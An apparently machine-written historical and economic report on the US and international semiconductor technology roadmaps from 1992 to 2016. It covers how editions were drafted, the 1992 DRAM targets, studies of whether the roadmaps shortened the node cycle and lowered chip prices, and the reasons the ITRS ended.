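# The semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps, 1992–2016: the NTRS and the ITRS

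## How the roadmaps were made and used

The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) and its successor, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), were shared plans for developing computer chips. The US chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), began the series with a workshop in 1992. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the last edition appeared in July 2016. Each edition covered about the next 15 years. It listed the technical targets that chips would have to meet each year for the industry to keep improving at its historical rate, the obstacles to meeting them, and some possible solutions. No firm had to follow the roadmaps, but chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and government agencies used them to decide what to work on and by when.

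### Transistors, nodes and Moore's law

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying a very large number of switches called transistors. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a US delegate to the roadmap's international committee, explained how a transistor works at a 2001 symposium, recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004). An electrode called the gate sits on a thin insulating layer above the silicon. A voltage on the gate draws electrons to the surface underneath, where they form a conducting path between two contacts, the source and the drain. Ideally, no current flows without the voltage. The roadmaps dealt almost entirely with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-silicon), the technology that pairs transistors of two opposite types.

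Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit on the same silicon. Processing a square centimetre of silicon costs only slightly more with each generation, so each transistor gets much cheaper. Progress is usually measured by feature size, the smallest dimension that a factory can reliably manufacture. A technology node is a generation of manufacturing technology, historically one that cut feature size by about 30%. This roughly halved the area of a circuit element, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. For most of this history, feature size shrank fastest in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard memory chip, whose makers care above all about packing cells tightly. By 2007 memory chips and processors were shrinking at different rates, and the ITRS had stopped using the word "node" because it no longer had a single meaning.

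Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip had been roughly doubling every year, and he saw no reason for that to change much for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling about every two years. Roadmap writers in the 1990s based their version of "Moore's law" on DRAM, where the number of bits per chip quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months. Over a roadmap's 15-year horizon, the count grows about 180-fold if it doubles every two years, 1,024-fold at the DRAM rate, and more than 32,000-fold at Moore's original rate.

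### From Japanese competition to an international roadmap

Most of what is known about the roadmaps' origins comes from people who were involved. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives the fullest account. Spencer and Seidel were both executives of SEMATECH, the consortium that US chipmakers founded in 1987 with half its early funding from the government. They wrote most of the account around 1995, when the roadmap was new and well regarded. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, relies on interviews with four SEMATECH staff who had worked on the first roadmap. Both accounts come from people sympathetic to the roadmap, but they agree on the order of events.

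Garcia reports that Japanese competition in the early 1990s was severe enough that US firms feared for their survival. The firms were already used to planning together. SEMATECH's founders had held a series of technical workshops in 1987 and 1988 to set the consortium's first five-year plan. In April 1991, the White House science office and the National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors, which Congress had created, brought nearly 100 people to North Carolina for a workshop called MicroTech 2000. The participants considered whether US industry could develop a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process roughly one generation ahead of existing forecasts and use it to make a 1-gigabit static memory chip by 2000. They thought it was technically possible, but Spencer and Seidel recall that others in the industry doubted the acceleration would pay.

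The advisory committee was due to end in 1992 and asked the SIA to carry on the work. The SIA formed a Technology Committee under Moore, by then chairman of Intel. Two other accounts give different but compatible reasons for the effort. George Scalise of the SIA, who attended the first planning meeting in 1991, told the National Research Council symposium that SEMATECH needed rethinking and had no roadmap to guide it. Doering remembered the government asking for a list of the industry's most urgent research needs.

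MicroTech 2000 had aimed at one product on one date, but Moore's committee set out needs for five successive generations, from 1992 to 2007. The committee also dropped the accelerated schedule. Its 1992 table put 0.12-micrometre features and the 1-gigabit static memory chip in 2004, four years later than the MicroTech goal.

About 200 people met in Irving, Texas, on 17–19 November 1992 and divided into 11 working groups. (Garcia's main text gives the year as 1993, but a letter to participants reprinted in the same report is dated 11 November 1992.) The SIA published the results in 1993 as two volumes of workshop conclusions and working-group reports. The title *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* first appeared on the 1994 edition, and the SIA later also applied it to the 1992 exercise. For the 1994 edition, almost 300 people in eight working groups met for one day in Boulder,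 Colorado, and extended the targets to 0.07 micrometres in 2010. The 1997 edition extended them to 0.05 micrometres (50 nanometres) in 2012 and shortened the near-term interval between nodes from three years towards two.

International work on the roadmap started in 1998 and the first full ITRS came out in 1999, though sources disagree about the dates. According to Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, the SIA invited its foreign counterparts to cooperate at the World Semiconductor Council in April 1998. The five associations revised the tables of the 1997 US edition that year and produced a complete joint edition in 1999. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) dates the international committee to 1997 and the first ITRS to 1998. The museum counts the 1998 update as an ITRS, while the roadmap's own editors called the 1999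 edition the first. The 1997 committee date is harder to reconcile with an invitation in April 1998, and this report follows Gargini, an Intel engineer who helped run both roadmaps, because he was closer to the events. After 1999, complete editions appeared in odd-numbered years and updated tables in even-numbered ones.

### Making an edition

The organisers worked from the top down. About six months before the Irving workshop, the SIA's Technology Committee set up a Steering Committee of about 20 senior people from industry and government, which chose the technical areas and the heads of the working groups. A separate committee supplied the framework and cost targets. The result was a one-page table of overall characteristics, such as feature size, bits per chip, chip size and wafer cost, for 1992 and each of the five later generations. A budget allotted 35% of the cost of processing a wafer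 (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) to lithography (the optical printing of circuit patterns), 25% to metal wiring and etching, and only 5% to measurement.

Using these numbers, the head of each working group wrote a draft roadmap for the group's area, such as lithography or packaging. Members received it about two weeks before the workshop, in a document of about 25 pages. The Steering Committee vetted every member to get a mix of chipmakers, suppliers, academics and officials, and allowed no substitutes.

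At Irving the groups met from seven in the morning until ten at night or later. Anyone who strayed from discussing needs had to drop money into a crystal bowl. The group heads presented their progress in joint sessions, where conflicts between areas emerged. The lithography group, for example, had to agree with the people responsible for wiring and for materials. In a final session, participants openly debated whatever the groups could not settle. According to Garcia, nothing drafted beforehand survived unchanged. The group heads stayed an extra day to write, and the Steering Committee had a rough draft by the following Tuesday.

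Later editions kept this order and made the reconciliation more systematic. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) describes how the coordinators drew up the overall tables early, had the working groups derive detailed requirements from them, and used the tables to find inconsistencies between the groups' roadmaps. The tables went through several revisions before publication. By 2007 the international version had 16 working groups, which met in France, the United States and Japan in a single year.

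The finished tables also marked whether manufacturers knew how to meet each target. In the executive summary of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007), white meant that manufacturable solutions existed and engineers were already optimising them, and yellow meant that a solution was known but needed more development. Another mark showed that manufacturers could meet a target with interim work-arounds. Red meant that nobody knew a manufacturable solution, and people in the industry called the red region the "Red Brick Wall".

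The editors wrote that red numbers were warnings, and that readers who took them for targets were making a serious mistake. Red could mean that the experts expected the industry to reach the number, perhaps late, by a route in which they had little confidence so far, or that they thought the industry would never reach it. The colour alone does not show which they meant. Gargini noted in 2002 that in most cases the red began within five years, on a roadmap covering fifteen.

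### The DRAM targets of 1992

The table below shows the first roadmap's DRAM targets, as Spencer and Seidel reprint them. The last column is calculated from the other three and gives the chip area per bit, in squares whose side is one feature size.

| Year | Feature size (micrometres) | Bits per chip | Chip size (mm²) | Area per bit (feature-size squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.50 | 16 megabits | 132 | 31.5 |
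| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits | 200 | 24.3 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits | 320 | 19.1 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit | 500 | 14.4 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits | 700 | 11.3 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits | 1,000 | 5.8 |

The number of bits per chip quadruples five times from 1992 to 2007, a factor of 1,024. Features five times smaller account for a factor of 25 (5²), and chips growing from 132 to 1,000 mm² account for about 7.6. Together these give a factor of about 189. The remaining factor of 5.4 has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from memory cell designs that take up less area at a given feature size.

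Cell design has to contribute a factor of about 1.3 in each of the first four steps, but 1.9 in the last, because feature size shrinks only from 0.12 to 0.10 while the number of bits still quadruples. It is hard to see an engineering reason to expect such a leap in cell design in 2007. The table makes more sense if the roadmap fixed the bit count by extending the trend, then fitted the other rows to it as well as possible.

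The cost figures fit the same reading. In the table, the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer falls slightly, from $4.00 to $3.50. At those rates, a 1992 chip costs $5.28 to process and a 2007 chip costs $35, but the 2007 chip holds 1,024 times as many bits. Ignoring defective chips, packaging and testing, the cost per bit falls by about 28% a year, in line with the 25–30% a year that the industry had achieved for decades.

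### Requirements and forecasts

Each number in the roadmap was a requirement the industry would have to meet by a given date to stay on its historical path, not a forecast of what would probably happen. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 1997 that it wanted "a Roadmap of technology needs, not solutions", and the ITRS editors wrote in 2007 that their roadmap was less a forecasting exercise than a way to show where research should go.

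The organisers of the 1994 edition assumed that the DRAM version of Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts objected because it was so difficult to keep up both the technical pace and the fall in cost. But according to Spencer and Seidel, the participants did not agree that a slowdown was coming or on a formula for one, and the coordinating committee kept the old rate. That rate was a good basis for a plan because it was the only one everybody could agree to plan around, but its adoption is little evidence of how many participants believed it would continue.

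In practice, the line between targets and forecasts blurred. Firms measured themselves against the roadmap and each other, so publishing a target could help bring it about. The ITRS editors granted that critics who called the roadmap a self-fulfilling prophecy were partly right. They considered it reasonable to base forecasts on targets for which solutions or acceptable work-arounds were known. In 1997 the Semiconductor Industry Association observed that leading companies treated the overall targets as deadlines to beat, so it expected many of its own numbers to be obsolete within two or three years.

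### Coordination without orders

The ITRS editors stated explicitly that taking part did not commit a company to anything. Firms still had a strong reason to take the roadmaps seriously, because no chipmaker can move to a new generation of technology alone. By 1997 the industry expected to need a replacement for conventional optical lithography at around 100 nanometres. A new exposure machine would have been useless without new light-sensitive coatings, new masks to carry the circuit pattern, and equipment to write, inspect and repair those masks. Different companies make these products, so a supplier that is ready three years early wastes its money and a late one delays everyone else.

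Suppliers had to deliver early test versions of their tools two to three years before chipmakers began production, and a shared published date let them all count back from the same year. The 2007 tables put DRAM with a 45-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring metal lines) in production in 2010, which meant test tools were due in 2007 or 2008. The economist Kenneth Flamm told the National Research Council symposium that the real work was naming the "showstoppers" and getting people to attack them. He knew of no earlier case in which a competitive industry had collaborated only on its technology investment.

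Research bodies used the roadmap more formally. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan and organised its departments around the roadmap's technical areas. When the 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with fabrication, SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those fields in 1993. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), through which the industry funds university research, also aligned its programmes with the roadmap, and the US government used it in setting priorities for chip research. The SEMATECH board's decision is good evidence of the roadmap's influence because it was specific and followed directly from the workshop's conclusion. The claim in Garcia that producers were saving 10 to 25% of their internal research costs is much weaker evidence, since it rests on what the report calls an informal look.

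Following the roadmap's dates could also be expensive. The 1997 tables showed factories moving from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers from 1999. Equipment makers prepared for that date, but chipmakers moved later, leaving the equipment makers to carry the development costs. The economist David Mowery, discussing the case at the symposium, did not blame the roadmap, which could not remove uncertainty. But he thought such a consensus puts firms at risk if they take its timeline literally, and may crowd out less orthodox ideas.

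### Why competitors could do this legally

Rivals who meet to agree on their industry's future invite attention from antitrust authorities. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk for joint research ventures but did not exempt them from antitrust law. It required courts to judge them by the rule of reason, which means weighing the effects on competition instead of treating the arrangement as illegal in itself. Ventures that notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were liable only for actual damages, not the triple damages that private plaintiffs can usually win. A venture that harmed competition could still lose in court, and the Act did not protect firms that exchanged price or sales information the research did not require. Flamm therefore overstated the protection when he described the roadmapping as explicitly legal under a limited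 antitrust exemption. Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the National Research Council session, said more accurately that the rule of reason would apply and triple damages would not.

The roadmaps stayed on the safe side of that line by dealing with technology that firms would need before they had products to compete over. The ITRS carried a notice that it disregarded commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. The SIA also gave the early editions away worldwide, including to Japanese competitors. Each company still made its own decisions about factories. When a participant at the symposium asked why an industry so good at coordinating research had never coordinated its investment in plants, Scalise replied that manufacturing had so far been one of the ways the firms competed.

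## Price and cost studies: did the roadmaps speed up progress?

Supporters of the roadmaps credit them with making chips improve faster. They argue that joint planning shortened the node cycle from three years to two during the 1990s, which made computing cheaper. Economists have a fair idea of how much the shorter cycle mattered, but it is much less clear whether the roadmaps caused it.

### From three years to two

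In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new long-range strategy under its chief executive, William Spencer. In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, Flamm (2009) describes the goal as cutting the time between nodes at member firms from three years to two, with the roadmap as a crucial element. Flamm, the economist who spoke at the 2001 symposium, was close to these events. As a Defense Department official, he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

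The 1992 and 1994 editions of the roadmap both spaced nodes about three years apart and put the 250-nanometre node in 1998. Chipmakers reached that node in 1997, and that year's edition shortened the planned spacing to two years.

The table below compares the 1994 edition's dates for the first DRAM shipments, which Spencer and Seidel reprint, with the actual dates. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) gives the actual dates, which come from the research firm VLSI Research and from Intel.

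| Feature size (nanometres) | Date in the 1994 edition | First volume production by any firm | First Intel microprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1998 | 1997 | 1997 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 100 planned, 90 actual | 2007 | 2003 | 2004 |
| 70 planned, 65 actual | 2010 | 2005 | 2005 |

Aizcorbe and colleagues also calculated how long the industry took to shrink features by 30%. The average fell from 3.0 years between 1969 and 1993 to 1.9 years between 1993 and 2005, which indicates a real and lasting speed-up.

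### What a faster cycle does to costs

Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, worked out how much difference this should have made. The cost of a circuit element, such as a transistor, is the product of two quantities:

cost per element = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ element)

The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose by about 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998, but factories also got more working chips out of each wafer. Flamm therefore treated the cost per area of "good" silicon, which excludes defective chips, as constant. With that assumption, each node halves the cost of an element because it halves the element's area. The cost falls by 21% a year if it halves every three years (0.5^(1/3) is about 0.79), and by 29% a year if it halves every two (0.5^(1/2) is about 0.71).

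Memory makers did better than this because they also designed more compact cells. Each DRAM generation put four times as many bits on a chip only about 1.4 times as large, so the area per bit fell by 65%. With a new generation every three years, the cost per bit falls by 30% a year, roughly as fast as DRAM prices fell from 1974 to 1995. With a new generation every two years, it would fall by 41% a year.

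In the late 1990s, however, the prices of both DRAM and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year. Even if designers had quadrupled the bits on a chip every two years without enlarging it, the cost per bit would have fallen by only 50% a year. Flamm concluded that temporary factors, such as weak demand and stiffer competition, must have caused much of the drop, and that price declines would eventually slow to somewhat over 40% a year.

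### How much of the price fall came from faster nodes

Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, linked the chip industry's shift to a two-year cycle in 1995 with the revival of American economic growth. Cheaper chips lowered the price of computers, and firms bought more computers. Greater use of capital added nearly a percentage point to annual growth after 1995, and information technology accounted for more than half of that. The industries producing the technology also accounted for about half of the pickup in productivity growth. Jorgenson's source for the shorter cycle was the ITRS's 2000 update, but he attributed the change to competition between chipmakers and noted that no existing model of the chip market explained it.

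In a 2009 paper, Flamm tried to measure the faster cycle's contribution using quality-adjusted prices, which correct a chip's price for improvements in what it can do. Microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. For DRAM, the rates were 8% and 53%.

The jump for DRAM is misleading. In the National Research Council's workshop record *Semiconductors* (2002), Spencer recalled that memory prices were flat from 1992 to 1995, while manufacturers made large profits, and then collapsed when the industry built too much capacity. Over the whole period from 1991 to 1999, DRAM prices fell by 34.5% a year, not much faster than their long-run rate of 30%.

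Flamm pointed out that price declines sped up across almost the whole industry, and took this as a sign that faster innovation had wide effects. But the figures include diodes and other simple components, which gain little from the newest nodes. Their prices went from rising by 4% a year to falling by 9%, a swing of 13 percentage points. Logic chips other than microprocessors and related products should have gained more, but their prices swung by only 12 points. Something other than smaller features must also have been pushing prices down.

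Flamm used a cost model like the one above to estimate how much new nodes cut the cost of making a given microprocessor design. He attributed the rest of the fall in prices to other factors, such as better designs and any reduction in profit margins. Manufacturing accounted for about half of the fall in the late 1990s, and he attributed one-sixth to one-third of that half to the move from three-year to two-year nodes. The faster cycle therefore explains about 8–17% of the total decline.

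The upper figure is easy to check. In six years, a two-year cycle delivers three nodes and a three-year cycle delivers two, so a third of the cost reduction comes from the extra node. Flamm's estimate probably understates the benefit, because his model counts the lower cost of smaller transistors but not their higher speed. The shorter cycle also appears to explain a larger share of the acceleration in price declines than of the declines themselves. A rough calculation from the same figures, comparing the logarithms of the yearly price changes, suggests that going from 21% to 29% explains about a quarter of the acceleration for microprocessors. All of these estimates concern the effect of the shorter cycle, whether or not the roadmap caused it.

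### Separating costs from profits

Falling prices can reflect thinner profits as well as better technology. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel took up this problem, although Oliner and Sichel had earlier used chip prices to infer the pace of technology. They first tested whether the apparent changes in price trends were more than random variation. For every possible break date, they compared the average rate of decline before and after, then tested whether the most likely break was statistically significant and whether the data supported another.

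Microprocessor prices showed clear breaks in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001. DRAM prices broke in late 1995, with weaker evidence of another break in late 2001. An index covering many kinds of chips gave only weak evidence of a single break, in 1995.

They then split the price changes into changes in cost per transistor, changes in the markup (the ratio of price to average cost), and a residual. The residual includes measurement error and improvements other than the number of transistors. For microprocessors they used Intel's accounts and chip output, and for DRAM those of Micron, the only major American producer. The table shows their results in percent a year. The rows do not add up exactly because the effects multiply.

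| | Price | Cost per transistor | Markup | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors, 1988–94 | −30.0 | −32.1 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Microprocessors, 1994–2001 | −63.1 | −34.7 | −5.3 | −25.0 |
| Microprocessors, 2001–04 | −40.5 | −25.5 | +11.2 | −23.4 |
| DRAM, 1990–95 | −14.9 | −24.6 | +14.5 | −1.2 |
| DRAM, 1995–2001 | −53.6 | −45.0 | −14.7 | −0.5 |
| DRAM, 2001–04 | −11.1 | −24.8 | +10.9 | +5.5 |

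The DRAM results fit a shorter node cycle, since Micron's costs fell much faster after 1995, although its markup changed even more. The microprocessor results fit less well, because Intel's cost per transistor was already falling by 32% a year before 1994 and fell only slightly faster afterwards. Most of the acceleration is in the residual, which Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute largely to better chip designs and buyers' greater willingness to pay for speed. Some of that speed came from smaller transistors, so the cost figures understate what new nodes contributed.

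Costs also fell more slowly after 2001, but Aizcorbe and colleagues found that technology had not slowed down. Features kept shrinking by 30% about every two years. Intel also supplied its production costs, excluding research and other overheads, for its most advanced high-volume microprocessors. These costs fell at a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The apparent slowdown seems to have come from changes in the mix of chips and in the scale over which Intel spread its overheads.

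Later price data were an even less reliable guide to technological progress. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that the official US index showed microprocessor prices barely falling while the chips kept improving rapidly. They attributed the discrepancy to a change in how Intel set its list prices, which the index's method could not account for.

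### When the cycle shortened

Since prices and costs are poor guides to the pace of progress, Aizcorbe and colleagues turned to the node dates. One of their sources was the ITRS. Its earlier editions dated the start of the two-year cycle to the mid-1990s, but the 2005 edition moved it to 1998. The researchers called the committee's method a "black box" and added dates from VLSI Research and Intel as a check. These pointed to 1993 or 1994, so the researchers concluded that the speed-up occurred between 1993 and 1998.

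Whether the roadmap could have caused the speed-up depends on when the speed-up began. If it began with a node introduced in 1993, equipment for that node would have been in testing by 1991, before the first roadmap workshop, because test tools were due two to three years before production. If it began in 1998, the 1997 edition could have prompted it, but faster nodes could not then explain the earlier break in prices in 1994 and 1995.

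The speed-up seems most likely to have begun around 1995. The case for an earlier date depends on VLSI Research's listing of a 600-nanometre process in 1993, which makes the step to 350 nanometres in 1995 look unusually fast. The 1992 roadmap lists 500 nanometres for 1992, and by that measure the step to 350 took the usual three years. The next step, to 250 nanometres, took two. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, also favours the mid-1990s. On that timing, equipment for the 250-nanometre node, the first to arrive early, was being tested in 1994 or 1995, late enough for the first roadmap to have influenced it. But the roadmap in force at the time still scheduled that node for 1998.

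### Other reasons to move faster

Intel had its own reason to speed up, because it had fallen behind in manufacturing after leaving the DRAM business in 1985. By Flamm's 2018 account, it was two years behind the DRAM makers at 1,000 nanometres in 1989 and three years behind at 800 nanometres in 1991. It narrowed the gap to one year at 350 nanometres and caught up at 250 nanometres in 1997. It did this by adopting a new node every two years while others took three, and it kept roughly to the two-year schedule until 2014.

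This explains Intel's pace before 1997 better than its pace afterwards. A company that is behind can buy equipment that its rivals have already made work. Once it is in front, it has to wait for suppliers to develop the next generation, and the roadmap was meant to coordinate suppliers. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps to set the industry's pace because Intel relied on other firms for materials and equipment. If so, Intel's catch-up and the roadmap were partly the same effort.

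In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai (2013) measured how fast microprocessors ran software rather than their prices. Performance grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989 and 50% a year from 1990 to 2000. Pillai's model also attributes the acceleration to suppliers, specifically to faster innovation by equipment makers. An effect of the roadmap should appear there, but the model does not explain why those firms sped up, and the period of faster growth begins two years before the first workshop.

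Jorgenson's preferred explanation was competition. Intel faced a stronger rival in AMD, while Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were becoming important elsewhere in the market. Aizcorbe (2006), in *Why Did Semiconductor Price Indexes Fall So Fast in the 1990s?*, found that shrinking margins at Intel accounted for about 6 percentage points of the average 24% quarterly fall in microprocessor prices between 1993 and 1999. Better products accounted for nearly all the rest. But competition can also make firms bring out better products sooner, which the margin figures do not rule out. Flamm accepted in 2004 that competitive pressure gave American firms a good reason to adopt new technology faster, with or without SEMATECH.

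Chipmakers had also kept to a common schedule long before they had a roadmap. Flamm describes Moore's law through the 1980s as a self-reinforcing expectation. Each company planned around it because it thought its competitors would do the same, even if a slower schedule would have been more profitable for everyone. Flamm credits the roadmap with changing this existing schedule, and writes that it "appears to have succeeded".

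### Why no firm could slow down

In the 1999 ITRS, the industry tried to return to its old schedule of three years between nodes, but the 130-nanometre node arrived in 2001, two years after the previous one. The 2000 update postponed the return to after 2005, and later editions continued to project a slower cycle. In 2009 Flamm reported that the industry had mostly not returned to the slower schedule.

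Each node required enormous spending on research and equipment, so a slower cycle might have raised profits across the industry. But no company could safely slow down alone, a situation Flamm compared to being on a bullet train. A company that slowed would gain no advantage if its rivals slowed too, and if they didn't, they would reach the market first with better chips.

This argument explains why the two-year cycle lasted, but it weakens the case that the roadmap determined the industry's pace. In the 1990s firms beat the published dates, and after 1999 they ignored the proposed slowdown. Competition was evidently strong enough to keep the industry on a two-year cycle when the roadmap projected a three-year one, and it could have helped start that cycle too. Flamm's reading is still possible, because firms may have needed a joint effort to speed up, even if such an effort was not enough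 to slow them down.

### The missing comparison

All of these studies compare the chip industry before and after the mid-1990s. The roadmaps, Intel's recovery, new Asian competitors and the boom in personal computers all came within a few years of one another, so researchers cannot separate their effects using the history of one industry. They also cannot compare leading chipmakers that had the roadmap with ones that did not, because even foreign competitors had the early editions.

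A better test would compare chips with an industry that had similar customers and a similarly divided supply chain, but no shared plan. Hard disks are one candidate. Spencer told the workshop in the National Research Council volume that the amount of data a disk could hold in a given area was growing by 60% a year, while the price per megabyte fell by 50% a year. Jorgenson reported that new equipment was doubling the capacity of fibre-optic cables every 6 to 12 months. Both technologies were advancing faster than chips, so progress in the 1990s was fast across computing hardware generally. But Spencer thought disk prices were falling largely because of pressure from memory chips, which makes disks a poor independent comparison. Researchers would also need to know whether the pace in these industries changed in the mid-1990s, not just whether it was fast.

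Even a good comparison would not show how the roadmap worked. Suppliers might have moved faster because the working groups found and solved problems early, or because large customers had announced firm dates. Flamm thought it might be impossible to tell these two explanations apart. Spencer had run SEMATECH when it adopted the two-year goal. The only reason he gave the workshop for choosing two years was that a group of companies had discussed it and decided it was possible, and therefore desirable.

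## Institutional records: why the ITRS ended

Companies set the ITRS schedule by discussion, so it depended on their willingness to keep taking part, and by 2016 fewer of them were willing. According to IEEE Spectrum's report on the last ITRS, reposted by Climateer Investing (2016), the SIA's reasons for stopping were "waning industry participation" and an interest in other initiatives. It is fairly clear when the roadmap's backers left, but harder to establish why, because chipmaking was becoming more concentrated, expensive and specialised at the same time.

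### The last two editions

The roadmap's organisers decided to reorganise it at a meeting in Taiwan in December 2012, more than three years before it closed, according to *What is the IRDS™?*, a history by IEEE, the engineering society that hosts the successor roadmap. The next edition, for 2013, kept the old form. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Explores Next 15 Years of Chip Technology* (2014), a press release of 1 April, named the same five sponsoring regions as before. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, counted 12 working groups on particular topics and five that cut across them. But *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on how the industry's institutions responded as chips approached physical limits, reports that this edition was the last that SEMATECH and the SRC supported.

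The 2015 edition, called ITRS 2.0, replaced the 17 groups with seven teams, listed in Semiconductor Digest. The More Moore team continued to cover smaller and denser circuits, and the Beyond CMOS team studied possible replacements for the silicon transistor. The other five covered whole systems, how to combine different components in one package, the components themselves, connections to the outside world, and factories.

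ITRS 2.0 also changed the order of work. Singer explained in *New roadmap, new strategy* that it started from a complete system and derived the requirements for chips and transistors, instead of beginning with targets for the chip. Singer, who edited the trade magazine *Solid State Technology*, saw the change in hindsight as a sign that the ITRS was nearing its end.

The SIA then told participants that it would not fund any more roadmaps. The industry association SEMI dates the announcement to the winter of 2015, with the last edition due the following spring, though it came out in July 2016. The SIA's press release, printed in Circuits Assembly, gave the reason as "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges". That explains little, since changing needs and hard problems were why the industry had wanted a roadmap. The remark about participation is more informative. IEEE's history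 does not mention the loss of funding, and says that the roadmap had outgrown chip manufacturing and needed a scientific organisation as its host.

Flamm gave a different date in 2018, writing that the last official roadmap was an incomplete one from 2012 and that Intel and others had reportedly withdrawn around then. The date is wrong, because the 2013 and 2015 editions followed. The 2012 version would have been an update between full editions, which may be why it looked incomplete. The withdrawals are harder to check, and Flamm cites no source for them. The ITRS lost SEMATECH's and the SRC's support soon afterwards, which would fit with the withdrawals but does not confirm that Intel left in 2012.

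### Fewer firms at the leading edge

Khan cites a VLSI Research count of firms with factories capable of the most advanced manufacturing, which fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, gives 19 for 2001 and four for 2016: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. SemiWiki's list leaves out memory specialists such as Micron, which probably explains part of the difference between the two counts.

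Some of the missing firms still sold chips but had stopped making them. AMD's factories became a separate company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009, and IBM's joined them in 2015. According to Communications of the ACM, both companies gave up their factories partly because leading-edge manufacturing was expensive and difficult.

A public roadmap suited an industry with dozens of chipmakers and even more suppliers, but a handful of large chipmakers can deal with their suppliers directly. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung each bought a stake in ASML, the leading developer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns. Several consortia had worked on EUV in the early 2000s, and Khan describes the purchases as a way for the three firms to concentrate their research in one supplier.

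Shared research also spreads quickly to competitors. IBM spent decades developing copper wiring for chips, and within a few years other firms were using it, many of which had done no basic research on it. By 2016, according to Semiconductor Digest, each leading company had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with anyone else's. Chipmakers still paid for outside research, but increasingly as clients. The SRC, for example, let members reserve their money for projects they chose, which Khan says turned part of the SRC into a private contract organisation.

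Khan's figures on SRC membership are weaker evidence, because the roadmap grew and became international while membership was falling. Full membership had been declining since the early 1990s and partial membership since the mid-1990s. SEMATECH's disappearance as a separate body came closer to the end of the ITRS, but Khan places it in the two years before the dissertation, after SEMATECH had stopped supporting the roadmap. The disappearance looks more like another result of consolidation than a cause of the ITRS's closure.

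### Slower and more expensive nodes

Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to the 14-nanometre node in 2014. Intel did not expect to sell chips from its next node before late 2018, so the interval had roughly doubled. In its 2016 annual report, the company acknowledged the end of "tick-tock", its practice of introducing a new node one year and a new processor design the next.

The industry had also lost one way of holding down costs. Processing a given area of silicon gets more expensive with each node, but larger wafers bring the cost back down. The last move to a larger size, 300 millimetres, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel's chief manufacturing technologist expected the industry to move to 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, at the 22-nanometre node. Intel reached that node in 2012 without them. SEMATECH's main project, the Global 450 Consortium, stalled after Intel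 and Samsung pulled out.

Whether a transistor gets cheaper at a new node depends on how much its area shrinks and how much the cost per unit area of working silicon rises. Flamm reports Intel figures in which the chip area per transistor fell by an average of 38% per node from 130 to 22 nanometres, less than the ideal 50%. At that rate, a transistor gets cheaper only if the cost per unit area rises by less than about 61% per node (1 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.61). With the ideal shrink, that cost could almost double before the saving disappeared.

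Khan reports that from 2013, firms presented data at industry conferences showing that the cost per transistor was rising at nodes below 28 nanometres. EUV was late, so manufacturers were still printing with 193-nanometre light and needed several exposures to make a single fine layer. Intel maintained that its own cost per transistor was still falling, which Khan thought might reflect its unusual manufacturing processes.

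Rising costs help to explain why so few firms were left, and they reduced the reward for keeping up with a common schedule. Technical trouble alone doesn't explain the closure well, because the roadmap was meant to find such trouble early and the organisers decided on a reorganisation two years before the 14-nanometre node arrived.

### Chips for different purposes

For much of the roadmap's life, the industry improved standard memory chips and processors, and product designers had to work with what was available. The ITRS's *System Integration* (2015), a chapter of the last edition, describes how this changed over the previous decade, as companies without factories designed custom chips for particular products. Khan gives several examples. Apple brought chip design in-house in 2008 and Amazon in 2015. Google developed its own chip for deep learning, and Microsoft used reprogrammable chips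 to run its search engine.

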